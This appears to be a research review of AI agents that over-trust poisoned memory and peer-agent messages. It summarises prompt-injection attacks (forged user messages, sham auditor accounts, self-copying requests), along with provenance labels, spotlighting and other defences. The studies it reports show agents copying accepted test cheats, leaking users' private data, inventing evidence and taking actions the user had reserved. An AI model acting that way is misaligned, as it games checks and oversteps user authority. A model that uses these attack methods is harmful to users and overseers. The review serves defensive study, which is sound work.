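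Permission only partly explains the cheating, because the record also showed the agents a method that worked. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. A rejected cheat stayed in the record as an example of code that passed the faulty test. Removing rejected cheats might work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test that.

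Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, another 64 planted agents submitted honest code, and no submission had a label. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so contact with a cheater does not always lead agents to cheat.

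Cheating also carried over to new problems, though mainly within one conversation. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The notes evidently passed on little of what had influenced the first agent, whereas poisoned notes changed later behaviour in other experiments.

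Messages from honest agents could reduce the spread of cheating. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 out of 84. But the warning had to come before the system accepted the cheat. With the same warning, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% when the record called it accepted. Agents gave more weight to the grade from an automated check than to a correct warning from an honest colleague.

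Models also differed here. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. But Anthropic's models may not always be more resistant than others. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The accounts office could have the same problem without any fraud. If a log shows the payments agent that the bank accepted several transfers to new accounts nobody had verified by phone, the agent may conclude that the office does not enforce its phone verification rule. But the bank's acceptance shows only that each account existed and could receive money.

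### A live network of agents

These experiments mostly lasted a few rounds and had fixed tasks. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents running on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. Each agent acted for a person, and a timer activated it every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages, traded goods and voted on one another's contributions. They had weeks of conversation history when the tests began.

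In one attack, the researchers sent one message to one agent, asking it to disclose its user's private wallet data and forward the request to another agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed the data and chose the next recipient. The message returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, using over 100 model calls, until the agents reached their action limits. Researchers had already shown with the Prompt Infection attack that hostile instructions can copy themselves between agents. In this attack, the agents complied with a request that was presented as a game and originally came from a sender with no special authority.

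In another attack, the attacker got a well-regarded agent to post a false warning that a third agent was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. The agent that posted the warning wrote 108 of the comments. One agent objected that the accusation had no basis and received more downvotes than upvotes. Microsoft Research does not report what happened when an unknown agent posted the same accusation, so it is unclear how much the first agent's reputation contributed.

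An agent can also be deceived when it checks a claim with its peers. The researchers registered three accounts with official-sounding names. All three contacted each targeted agent about an invented audit, and each named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. Many of the targeted agents complied. One listed five of its private contacts with summaries of their conversations, and another added text from the attacker to its own system instructions. Checking with several peers is sensible when they are independent, but one attacker controlled all three accounts. Some agents refused, reasoning that agreement among accounts does not prove who they are.

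The fourth attack resembles the accounts office most closely. The attacker told one agent that it was responsible for helping a second agent settle in, and asked it to report back on the second agent's setup. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire rather than forwarding the message, and over five messages the second agent disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact. The second agent correctly identified the first as the sender, but even perfect recognition of peers would not have revealed the attacker, because the questionnaire contained no trace of them.

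Microsoft Research presents these as case studies, without success rates or control groups. They show that the attacks can work on agents with real histories, but not how often, or how much the effect depends on the sender being an agent.

A defence that nobody had designed also emerged on the platform. One agent began to post frequent warnings about suspicious content, although its system instructions contained only a general request to protect its user's private data. After discussions started by the researchers' attacks, another agent wrote a manifesto on privacy, which became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had previously succeeded, and some new agents adopted its norms before encountering any attack.

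That fits Vaid's finding that honest warnings reduce cheating, and it means influence between agents can protect as well as harm. But the defence depended on agents accepting advice from peers in a public forum, and the campaign against the innocent agent had also begun as a warning there. An agent would have needed evidence about the conduct described to tell the useful warning from the false one, because it could not distinguish them by the form or popularity of the posts.

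## Whether the weakness is general

The claim that agents rely too much on memory and peer messages can be general in three senses. The universal claim is that every agent architecture has the weakness, so a single counterexample would refute it. The default claim is that most architectures have it unless developers add safeguards. The impossibility claim is that no design that lets a model read such text can avoid it, even with safeguards. Evidence for one claim may not bear on another. For example, tests of current products could establish the default claim, but they couldn't show what a better design might achieve.

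### Four premises

The case for a general weakness has four premises:

1. Memory and peer messages enter the same context as instructions.
2. Outsiders can affect what those channels carry.
3. The model's reliance on a text does not follow the text's true origin closely enough.
4. That reliance can reach actions with serious consequences.

A system has the weakness if all four hold for it, and developers can protect it by making any one of them false.

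They can address the first premise by keeping outside text away from the model that acts. Under strict privilege separation, one model reads untrusted text, and a second model, which has the tools, never sees it. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that such an agent couldn't even read open bug reports, because any report might contain an injection. The paper instead lets the first model pass on only restricted types of data, such as a number or a choice from a fixed list, so the second model can learn something about the bug but cannot receive a command. This systematically prevented injections in three applications, but some applications would lose functionality under this design.

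Typed channels stop an agent from following instructions in outside text, but they don't stop it from relying on false data. If the clerk agent could send only a supplier's name, an amount and a bank account number, a fraudster's account number would pass as easily as a genuine one.

An office could instead close the system, so that only its own staff and agents can write to memory or send messages. That is hard for an agent whose job is to read email, and the agents inside may still exceed their authority. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems with no attacker. In each of its 600 office tasks, the user requests some work and reserves certain actions for later approval. In one, the agents must check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but they may not issue any payment until the user approves, even though the payment tools are available throughout. When supervisors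 delegated the work to other agents, the system took a reserved action in 11.7% of tasks, averaged over five models. The second premise is therefore narrower than it needs to be, because an honest agent inside the system can also lack the right to make a decision.

The third premise does not hold equally for every model. In Louck and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package. A small student experiment shows that an agent can read a poisoned note without relying on it. The students planted false facts, such as a wrong rent, in a finance assistant's memory. The false note was among the five retrieved memories in 96.5% of 600 trials, but the assistant gave the false value in only 8.8%. Read-only account records seemed to help. The assistant gave the false value in 10.7% of trials without them and 6.8% with partial records, though the difference could be chance. In a separate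 test with 18 trials per setting, the assistant used the false value five times when consulting its lookup tool was optional and once when it was required.

Such a tool protects an agent only if the tool can settle the question. The office's records would show the supplier's old account number whether the change of bank was genuine or fraudulent. In addition, the students' assistant only answered questions and could not move money.

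Developers cannot rely on more capable models to solve the problem. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on long tasks with 56 attack scenarios and found that greater capability does not by itself make a model robust. A model that resists a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) sent emails to an assistant whose user had asked it only to read them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to fewer than 1% of the original emails, some of which falsely claimed that it had permission. When the attacker could revise its emails after a failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

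The most common successful tactic was to include a forged earlier message from the user. In one example, the model had recognized a plain claim of permission as the sender's assertion, but it mistook the forged message for the user's instruction. The best of these emails also worked, without further revision, on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%. Newer models may do better, but GPT-5.5's perfect score came from a fixed test, so it doesn't show how the model would perform against a persistent attacker.

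Developers can make the fourth premise false by putting a check between the model and the action. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) presents software that does this. Before the agent reads any tool result, the software finalizes every call that changes something. It allows a call only if the user's request states every argument that determines whom or what the call affects. No attack succeeded in 13,935 episodes of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in tool results. Older defences that have the agent's own model write the security rules did much worse. Of the 15 mostly small models tested, 14 wrote rules that let attacks through under one defence, and 11 did so under another.

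CapLite is a good counterexample to the universal claim, although an agent that can only write summaries would be a simpler one. CapLite could also stop a stored note from choosing the payee, because the account number would have to be in the user's request. But the payments agent's requests come from the clerk agent. If CapLite treated the clerk agent as the user, it would find the false number in the request and allow the transfer. The check has to trace the account number to a person with authority over the payment.

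### Comparisons across designs

The evidence for the default claim is strong but uneven. All five memory systems in MemoryDojo let planted text affect later tasks, and all 18 models in the malware experiment ran malware for a peer. To find out how much the design contributes, researchers have to change it while keeping the tasks the same.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful requests to a single agent and to 12 other arrangements. They varied how the agents divided the work, which agents could communicate, and how much they could see of their own and each other's history. With four specialists and private memory, GPT-4o agents completed these shares of the harmful tasks:

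| Arrangement | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Supervisor with specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Pipeline | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Open network | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Systems with several agents were usually less safe than a single agent, but no layout was the least safe everywhere. Safety also depended on how a supervisor divided the work. In the browser, a supervisor with one worker completed 5% of the harmful tasks, while a supervisor with two specialists completed 38%, or 3.8 times the single agent's rate. Hagag and colleagues think the specialists failed to recognize the harm because each saw only a small step, while the supervisor divided the task without judging whether it was safe. The specialists did slightly better than the single agent on harmless browser tasks, so testing only ordinary performance would not have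 revealed the problem.

Sharing the full history between agents did not reliably help. In coding tasks, it raised the harmful completion rate from 17.5% to 23.8% under a supervisor but lowered it from 20.6% to 15.0% in an open network. The model often mattered more than the design. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks however the agents divided the work, while Qwen3-VL completed 9% alone and 40% with two specialists.

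These tests show what can happen when an agent accepts another agent's instruction without seeing the request behind it, as the payments agent does. They don't cover poisoned memory or hostile peer agents, because the attacker is the user.

MasDrift found a similar pattern with honest users. Single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks and peer networks in 0.7%, compared with 11.7% for supervisor hierarchies. The rate in hierarchies rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. The number of workers doesn't explain the higher rate, because networks of eight peers had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy and stayed below 1%. Developers still have a reason to choose hierarchies, which completed all the required work in 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for peer networks.

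Xu, Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to supervisors, who restate the user's request for workers that never see the original, but this can be only part of the explanation. Three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, yet the model that judged the transcripts flagged the user's restriction as weakened or missing in only 1.3%. Most of the workers that overstepped had apparently received the restriction and acted anyway. They may have treated the assignment as permission, though the experiment did not test this.

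GPT-5.6 Sol showed the reverse pattern. The restriction was weakened or missing in 50.5% of its three-level runs, but the agents took a reserved action in only 1%. Across all hierarchies, the rate of reserved actions was 24.9% when Sol supervised cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers, compared with 1.0% when Sol filled every role and about 9% when Nano did.

The researchers also tried two checks on tool calls. In one, a separate model derived a policy from the user's original request, and software checked every call against it. This reduced reserved actions for all the models and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. In the other, agents passed the policy along to one another, and each agent could narrow it but not widen it. That stopped every reserved action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, because supervisors removed permissions that workers later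 needed. In the main runs, the software approved every call that needed the user's confirmation, so the first check might perform better with a real user.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) compared single agents with multi-agent systems on web tasks and found that whether an attack succeeded often depended on the model. In one attack, safety instructions reduced a single agent's exposure to hostile text by 40% to 75%, because the agent avoided the malicious site. Agents in a group were less able to stop an attack in advance, because each had only part of the context. This fragmentation sometimes protected a group by accident, when an agent could not find the tool the attack required.

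### Whether any design can be free of it

The impossibility claim has a proof behind it, but the proof depends on a condition. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian divide what an agent observes in a state of the world w into verified evidence, z, and unverified information, u:

O(w) = (z(w), u(w)).

Suppose two states produce the same observation. In one, the supplier has emailed to say it has changed banks, and the agent should pay the new account. In the other, a fraudster has sent an identical email, and the agent should not pay. Because the agent cannot distinguish the states, it must pay with the same probability, p, in both. It pays the fraudster with probability p and refuses the genuine supplier with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

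If 2 out of 100 such emails are fraudulent, an agent that always pays makes 2 bad payments, and one that never pays blocks 98 good ones. An agent that decides by tossing a coin makes 1 bad payment and blocks 49 good ones on average. A more capable model can't do better without more evidence.

The theorem does not establish that such a pair of states exists in every system, because that depends on what the agent can verify. A phone call to the supplier on a number already on file would usually distinguish the two states. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect unverifiable claims to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but that is a forecast. The proof also covers only acting on a text, whereas an agent can read an email and leave the decision to a person. The impossibility claim is therefore too strong. The proof supports the narrower conclusion that an agent cannot always act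 correctly on claims that neither it nor anyone else has checked.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on filters that rewrite a model's input before the model reads it. Under their assumptions, no filter can leave harmless inputs unchanged, make every output safe and be continuous, meaning that a small change in the input never causes a jump in what the filter passes on. Roughly, if a harmless input can be changed gradually into a harmful one, a continuous filter that leaves harmless inputs unchanged cannot suddenly start altering them at the boundary. It must therefore let at least some borderline inputs through, and under a further condition some clearly unsafe ones too. A filter can avoid this limit by blocking every email about a new account, including the honest ones. The theorem does not rule out better training or a different architecture.

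### Whether it is only prompt injection

Attacks through memory and peer messages have much in common with other prompt injection, and a sceptic might say they are just new routes for it. In both cases, an outsider's text enters a shared context and the agent gives it more weight than it deserves. If the text first arrives in an email, an agent that handles that email properly also protects every later session and every agent it works with.

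Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If prompt injection requires text that the model treats as an instruction, a false account number doesn't qualify. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use the term more broadly, for a violation of contextual integrity. This theory of privacy judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting, which cover the sender, the receiver, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions for passing it on. An email that falsely claims the department head has approved a refund misstates those conditions. The false account number would also count as an injection under this definition, but so would many other ways of deceiving an agent, which don't all have the same remedy.

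Even so, memory and relaying make defence harder. When the origin of a text is lost, so is evidence that a filter might have used, such as the sender's address. Malicious text can also stay in memory after an attack, so someone must clean it up. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on multi-agent security and found far less research on recovery than on how attacks spread.

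When agents relay messages, an outsider can reach an agent that never reads outside text directly. The review describes attacks in which outside content passes through trusted agents to one that can run code or send email. Each step can look valid by itself, because the system accepts the input, the task seems reasonable and the sender is allowed to delegate it. The violation becomes clear only when someone traces the whole path.

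Relaying can also make an attack more likely to succeed, but researchers have to remove the link between the agents to test this. If the payments agent would pay just as often after reading the email itself, the system has inherited a single agent's weakness. If the link makes payment more likely or gives the attacker access to more powerful tools, the system has amplified the weakness. By this test, the malware experiment mostly shows an inherited weakness, because direct requests compromised almost as many models as peer requests did. Other failures need several parts, as when a later agent combines fragments that are harmless separately, and some, such as collusion, cannot occur with one agent.

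### The cost of distrust

Agents that doubted every message could not work together, so some of their trust is necessary. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, measured the cost of making agents more suspicious. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a harmful instruction. The attack succeeded if the agents ordered the laboratory's robot to start a dangerous reaction. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The averages were as follows:

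| Defence | Attacks that failed | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to be wary | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to resist and warn others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing an attack | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

General instructions to be careful made the agents safer but much less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o resisted every attack when told to warn others, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 16.7%. The false memories, which the researchers wrote about attacks unrelated to the one in the test, caused no such drop on average. The agents treated these memories as their own experience, so the defence depends on the same trust in memory that attackers exploit.

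The models date from 2024 or earlier, and accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. Still, the results show that agents can be both suspicious and cooperative, and that an example of how to handle an attack can work better than a general warning.

Genuine memory can also make agents more careful. In tests by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, users delegated a limited kind of work to an agent, and a colleague then requested something outside those limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests when it had no history with the colleague, but 7.0% after a history of ordinary requests. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 36.2% to 24.5%. An office that removed its agents' memory to prevent poisoning would lose this benefit.

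The need for trust is a good reason not to make agents suspicious of everything, but it doesn't show that their current trust is justified. An agent can trust another agent on some decisions and not on others.

### OWASP's list of risks

OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks, treats memory and messages between agents as separate problems. In its top ten for agents, introduced in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the sixth entry is memory and context poisoning and the seventh is insecure communication between agents. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes the seventh as messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. In its example, an attacker registers a fake peer by copying a genuine agent's description, and the other agents accept the fake.

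The clerk agent's message does not fit that description well, because it is authentic and unaltered. If it carried a hidden instruction, it would belong under the first entry, goal hijacking, which includes goals planted in another agent's output. The eighth entry, cascading failures, covers a false signal that spreads from one agent to the next. The closest match to the accounts office is an example under the ninth entry, on people who trust agents too much. In that example, a poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets company policy, and an employee approves the fraudulent payment.

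OWASP (2025) based its list on input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, not on a measured rate of harm, so a place on it means that experts consider a risk important. The launch article cites an attack on Gemini's memory for the sixth entry but names no incident for the seventh. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks on how thoroughly they address 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's work on agents came first with 65.3% coverage. To estimate how often deployed agents act on false notes or messages, someone would have to count both the incidents and the occasions on which an agent relied on such text.

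## Labels of origin that the model reads

The simplest remedy for misplaced reliance is to tell the model where each text came from. When the clerk agent opens its note on Thursday, it could find this instead of a bare account number:

| | |
|---|---|
| Note | The supplier's new account number is 4471 0926 |
| Source | Email to the office inbox on Monday, sender's identity not checked |
| Confirmed with the supplier | No |
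| Permitted use | Reason to phone the supplier, but not to choose where money goes |

The source and the missing confirmation are provenance, and the permitted use is a trust label. Software can fill in the source because it fetched the email, but a person has to decide the permitted use. The label is just more text in the model's context and doesn't block anything, so it protects the supplier only if the model applies it to the right statement and acts differently because of it.

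### Spotlighting

Early labels only separated outside text from the developer's instructions. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to do this in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words of the text. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read. In each case, the system instructions explain the mark and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

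The researchers wrote 1,000 documents that each contained an instruction to reply with a single keyword. An attack succeeded if the model replied with the keyword instead of doing its task. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarized the documents without a defence, 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded. A warning in the system instructions made almost no difference, but adding delimiters roughly halved the rate. Datamarking reduced it to about 3%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well.

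Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters because an attacker who learns the symbol can forge the end of the marked passage. They suggested a random mark that changes with every call. If the mark has k characters drawn from a set of N, an attacker has a 1/Nᵏ chance of guessing it, or one in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. *RAISED* (2026), an October paper on prompt injection in agents, still uses delimiters as its version of spotlighting.

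A random mark prevents forgery, but the model may still ignore it. Hines and colleagues wrote that they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google inserted a mark every eight characters in an email. It attributed the benefit mainly to the marks breaking the hostile command into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to recognize it as a command. If so, the model was hardly using the mark as information about origin. Breaking up commands would do little against a false account number, which the model has to read correctly to do its job.

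Spotlighting also did badly against attackers who could revise their text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as rarely as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a public competition found another 265 attacks that worked. The researchers describe a version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, so their result does not show how well random datamarking would resist adapted attacks.

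### Naming the sending agent

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) extended labels to messages between agents. In their attack, hostile text in a document makes each agent that reads the text copy it into its output. They tested the attack on chains of agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Attacks involving scams, false content or malicious links counted as successful if the last agent passed the harmful output to the user without revealing the hostile text. When each agent saw only part of the earlier messages, hostile text that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent.

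Lee and Tiwari's label, LLM tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of its message. On its own, it reduced the attack success rate by only 5%. They did not find this surprising, because ordinary prompt injections also work when the model's input makes clear that a text is an email.

Tagging worked much better in combination with other defences. Datamarking alone stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted the attack to it. With datamarking and tagging together, none succeeded. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time when the researchers combined tagging with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and 16% of the time when they combined it with repeating that request around each message. Tagging alone may be weaker because a name gives the model no rule about what the sender may decide. The researchers wrote all these attacks by hand, and they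 warn that automatically generated ones may get past tagging.

The payments agent already knows who sent the message, so a tag with the clerk agent's name would add nothing.

Lee and Tiwari also found that text can persuade a model to rate it more highly. This is a reason not to let a model write the labels, since software that simply records a sender's name can't be persuaded this way. In a simulated town, agents stored memories, and a model rated the importance of each from 1 to 10, which affected which memories the agents later retrieved. GPT-4o gave the hostile text an average rating of 1.94, but gave it a 10 when the text also tried to influence the rating. Without that addition, the attack soon died out.

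### Changing only the label

A fall in the attack success rate doesn't show whether a model took the label into account. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by changing only the label. In each of its 450 tasks, an agent must choose its next action from a context that mixes trusted and untrusted information. The researchers examined three decisions per task (the choice of tool and two of the values passed to it), or 1,350 per model.

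They added one statement to the context and marked its source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The statement supported either the right answer or a competing one. For example, when a customer wanted to exchange some items, the competing answer was to cancel the order. They also gave the model an explicit policy that only the user's current request, trusted current records and applicable policies could determine the answer.

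Across five open-weight models, switching the marker changed the decision in 5.4% of cases with a competing statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. When the marker on a competing statement switched from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of decisions went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

A statement can also make a model less sure of the right answer without changing its decision. To detect this, the researchers measured the model's support for the right answer in log-odds. If the model gives a token the probability p, the token's log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). For an answer of several tokens, the score is the sum

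v = Σₜ ln(pₜ / (1 − pₜ)).

On four of the models, a competing statement lowered this score by an average of 2.079 when its marker was trusted and 1.098 when its marker was untrusted. If the right answer is a single token with a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1), a fall of 1.098 divides the odds by 3 and lowers the probability to 75%. A fall of 2.079 divides the odds by 8 and lowers the probability to 53%. Under the policy, untrusted statements should not have counted at all, yet they had about half the effect of trusted ones.

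The error rates show a similar pattern on average, but the models differ greatly (all figures are percentages of decisions):

| Model | No added statement | Competing statement marked trusted | Competing statement marked untrusted | Marked untrusted, no policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
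| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1 | 14.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 27.2 |
| All five | 6.7 | 12.2 | 9.5 | 14.9 |

Llama made good use of the label. An untrusted competing statement raised its error rate by only 1.3 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for a trusted one. Qwen3-30B made nearly as many errors with either label. (Following a competing statement marked as trusted isn't clearly a mistake, so that column is better read as a measure of influence.)

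The explicit policy reduced errors with untrusted statements from 14.9% to 9.5%. Mistral accounts for most of the improvement, while DeepSeek did not improve. The policy also reduced errors with trusted statements, from 15.9% to 12.2%, so part of its benefit came from general caution. Without the policy, the error rate was only 1 percentage point lower for untrusted statements than for trusted ones; with the policy, it was 2.7 points lower. Labels seem to have little effect unless the instructions also explain how to treat labeled statements.

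### When the labelled text is the only evidence

In the tests above, the context always contained enough trusted evidence to settle the decision. Liao and colleagues also removed one piece of evidence for the right answer, then restored it either as trusted evidence or as an external note that had no authority over the decision. With the fact missing, a Qwen and a Mistral model got 58.7% of decisions wrong. The error rate fell to 6.1% when the fact was restored as trusted evidence and to 7.7% when it was restored as an external note. The models gave the same answer under both labels in 96.9% of cases.

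The fact was correct, so using it did no harm in the test. But the models used it almost regardless of its label, as with the attributed claims in Louck and colleagues' test.

In another case, the user authorized two bags for a flight, while an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. It chose four when the researchers removed the user's authorization, and two again when they also removed the old preference. This pattern, in which unauthorized information causes an error only after trusted evidence is removed, occurred in 2.4% of comparisons.

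The clerk agent's note is the only source for the new account number, so it resembles these cases more than the earlier ones. The models in the audit had to answer with a tool call, and an agent that could stop and ask someone might handle a labelled note better.

The audit has other limits. Calculating the log-odds requires access to token probabilities, so the researchers used open-weight models. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the strongest current models. The markers were lines of text in the prompt, so the audit did not test whether models can track a text's origin through real memory or tool channels. The tasks deliberately included competing information, so the error rates do not estimate how often deployed agents make errors.

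People also find it hard to judge which decisions each source may settle. Three outside annotators relabelled a sample of the data, and their consensus matched the researchers' labels in 78.9% of 2,400 cases. An office that wrote a permitted use for every note would probably have similar disagreements.

### Correct labels on hostile tools

An accurate label can also miss the danger. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studies WebMCP, a draft standard that lets a web page offer tools, such as a checkout function, to a visiting agent. Any script on the page can offer tools, including scripts from advertisers. In the paper's system, the browser labels every tool as trusted, in need of attention or untrusted, and gives each script a credential for the tools it registers. Page scripts cannot forge these credentials, unlike the source labels in the FARMA attack.

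The researchers then hid instructions either in a tool's description or in the content it returned. An attack succeeded if the agent called a malicious tool and the attacker received the data. They ran each combination 80 times and added stronger defences step by step:

| Defence | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through returned content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
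| Labels only | 71 | 38 |
| Software strips the text by rule | 25 | 2 |
| A second model inspects the text | 0 | 2 |

With labels alone, 89% of the attacks through descriptions and 48% of those through returned content still succeeded, about as many as with no defence. The browser issued a credential to every script that registered a tool, including a malicious advertising script, so that script's tools could carry a trusted label. The browser also assigned the label at registration, before there was any returned content to judge.

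Lee and colleagues correctly say that labels are sufficient for tools with no legitimate origin, but this helps little here because any script on the page that registers a tool gets a valid credential. The credentials did prevent scripts from overwriting or removing one another's tools. Such attempts succeeded 20 times out of 20 without the credentials and never with them. The browser enforced this protection itself, so it did not depend on how the model read a label.

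The second step removed text by rule, without judging its meaning. This worked less well when the malicious tool's name suited the task, because the agent called the tool based on its name. As the researchers made the names more relevant, the attacks' success rate rose from 0% to 70%. In the last step, a second model with no access to tools read the tool descriptions and the content that tools returned before either reached the main agent. This stopped every attack through descriptions, whatever the tool's name. Two attacks through returned content still succeeded, and in both the agent had called the malicious tool before the inspection was complete.

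An attacker who knew the inspector's instructions and could see the results of each attempt defeated it with 15 of 16 hostile descriptions, usually after one revision. The attacker moved the hostile content into the tool's name, which the inspector did not cover. Lee and colleagues propose holding back all calls until the software has checked everything the agent can see about a tool, including its name.

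The inspection did not clearly reduce the number of tasks completed. Agents completed 56 of 80 tasks with the full defence and 61 of 80 when there was no attack, a difference that could easily be chance. They completed 66 while under attack with no defence, apparently because the malicious tool's name prompted them to carry out more of the checkout process. Comparing the defence with that figure would therefore overstate its effect on task completion. The inspection also requires extra model calls, which take time and money.

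Another experiment shows why a label needs to cover a tool's output as well as the tool. A tool on one page returned text directing the agent to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs without a defence. It still succeeded in 70% when the browser removed the tool after the page change, because the text was still in the conversation. When the full system also cancelled the label on that text, the attack succeeded in none of the runs.

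### Training models to respect a marker

Models may ignore labels because their training never gave the labels a fixed meaning. StruQ, a training method from 2024, reserves special tokens to separate instructions from data and trains the model to ignore any instructions in the data. A filter removes these tokens from outside text so attackers cannot forge them. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) describes two successors: SecAlign, which trains the model on pairs of desirable and undesirable answers, and Meta SecAlign, which applies this approach to larger models.

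These methods work well against known attacks. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), hand-written attacks on StruQ succeeded close to 0% of the time, but automatically optimized attacks succeeded about 60% of the time. Nasr and colleagues defeated StruQ in every case they tried, where success meant getting the model to produce a phrase the attacker had chosen. Their adaptive attack on Meta SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time on AgentDojo, up from the 2% reported in the Meta SecAlign paper.

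The training examples may be part of the problem. *LocalAlign* (2026) points out that StruQ and Meta SecAlign both learn from injections that researchers wrote by hand or built from templates. It also found that an attack is more likely to get past SecAlign if the answer the attacker wants is close to the correct one. For example, a payment to the right supplier but the wrong account would be very close to the correct payment.

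Training can also make a model less useful. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* found that models may learn shortcuts instead of the intended distinction, and that these shortcuts are associated with refusing harmless requests. A payments agent with this problem might reject genuine invoices because they are worded like commands.

### Separate embeddings for separate sources

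Another approach changes how the model represents text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Normally a word has the same embedding in a user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding text. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that such models cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly unless something else separates instructions from data. The proof does not imply that attacks must succeed often.

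Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave data tokens their own embeddings by rotating the ordinary ones. Their method divides the numbers in an embedding into pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(a, b) → (−b, a).

The software decides which tokens count as data and builds that label into the model's input, so an outsider cannot change a token's role by imitating a delimiter. The researchers trained six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. For comparison, they trained the same models with normal embeddings and labels the model reads in the text, using special tokens around the data and a written explanation of which part was which.

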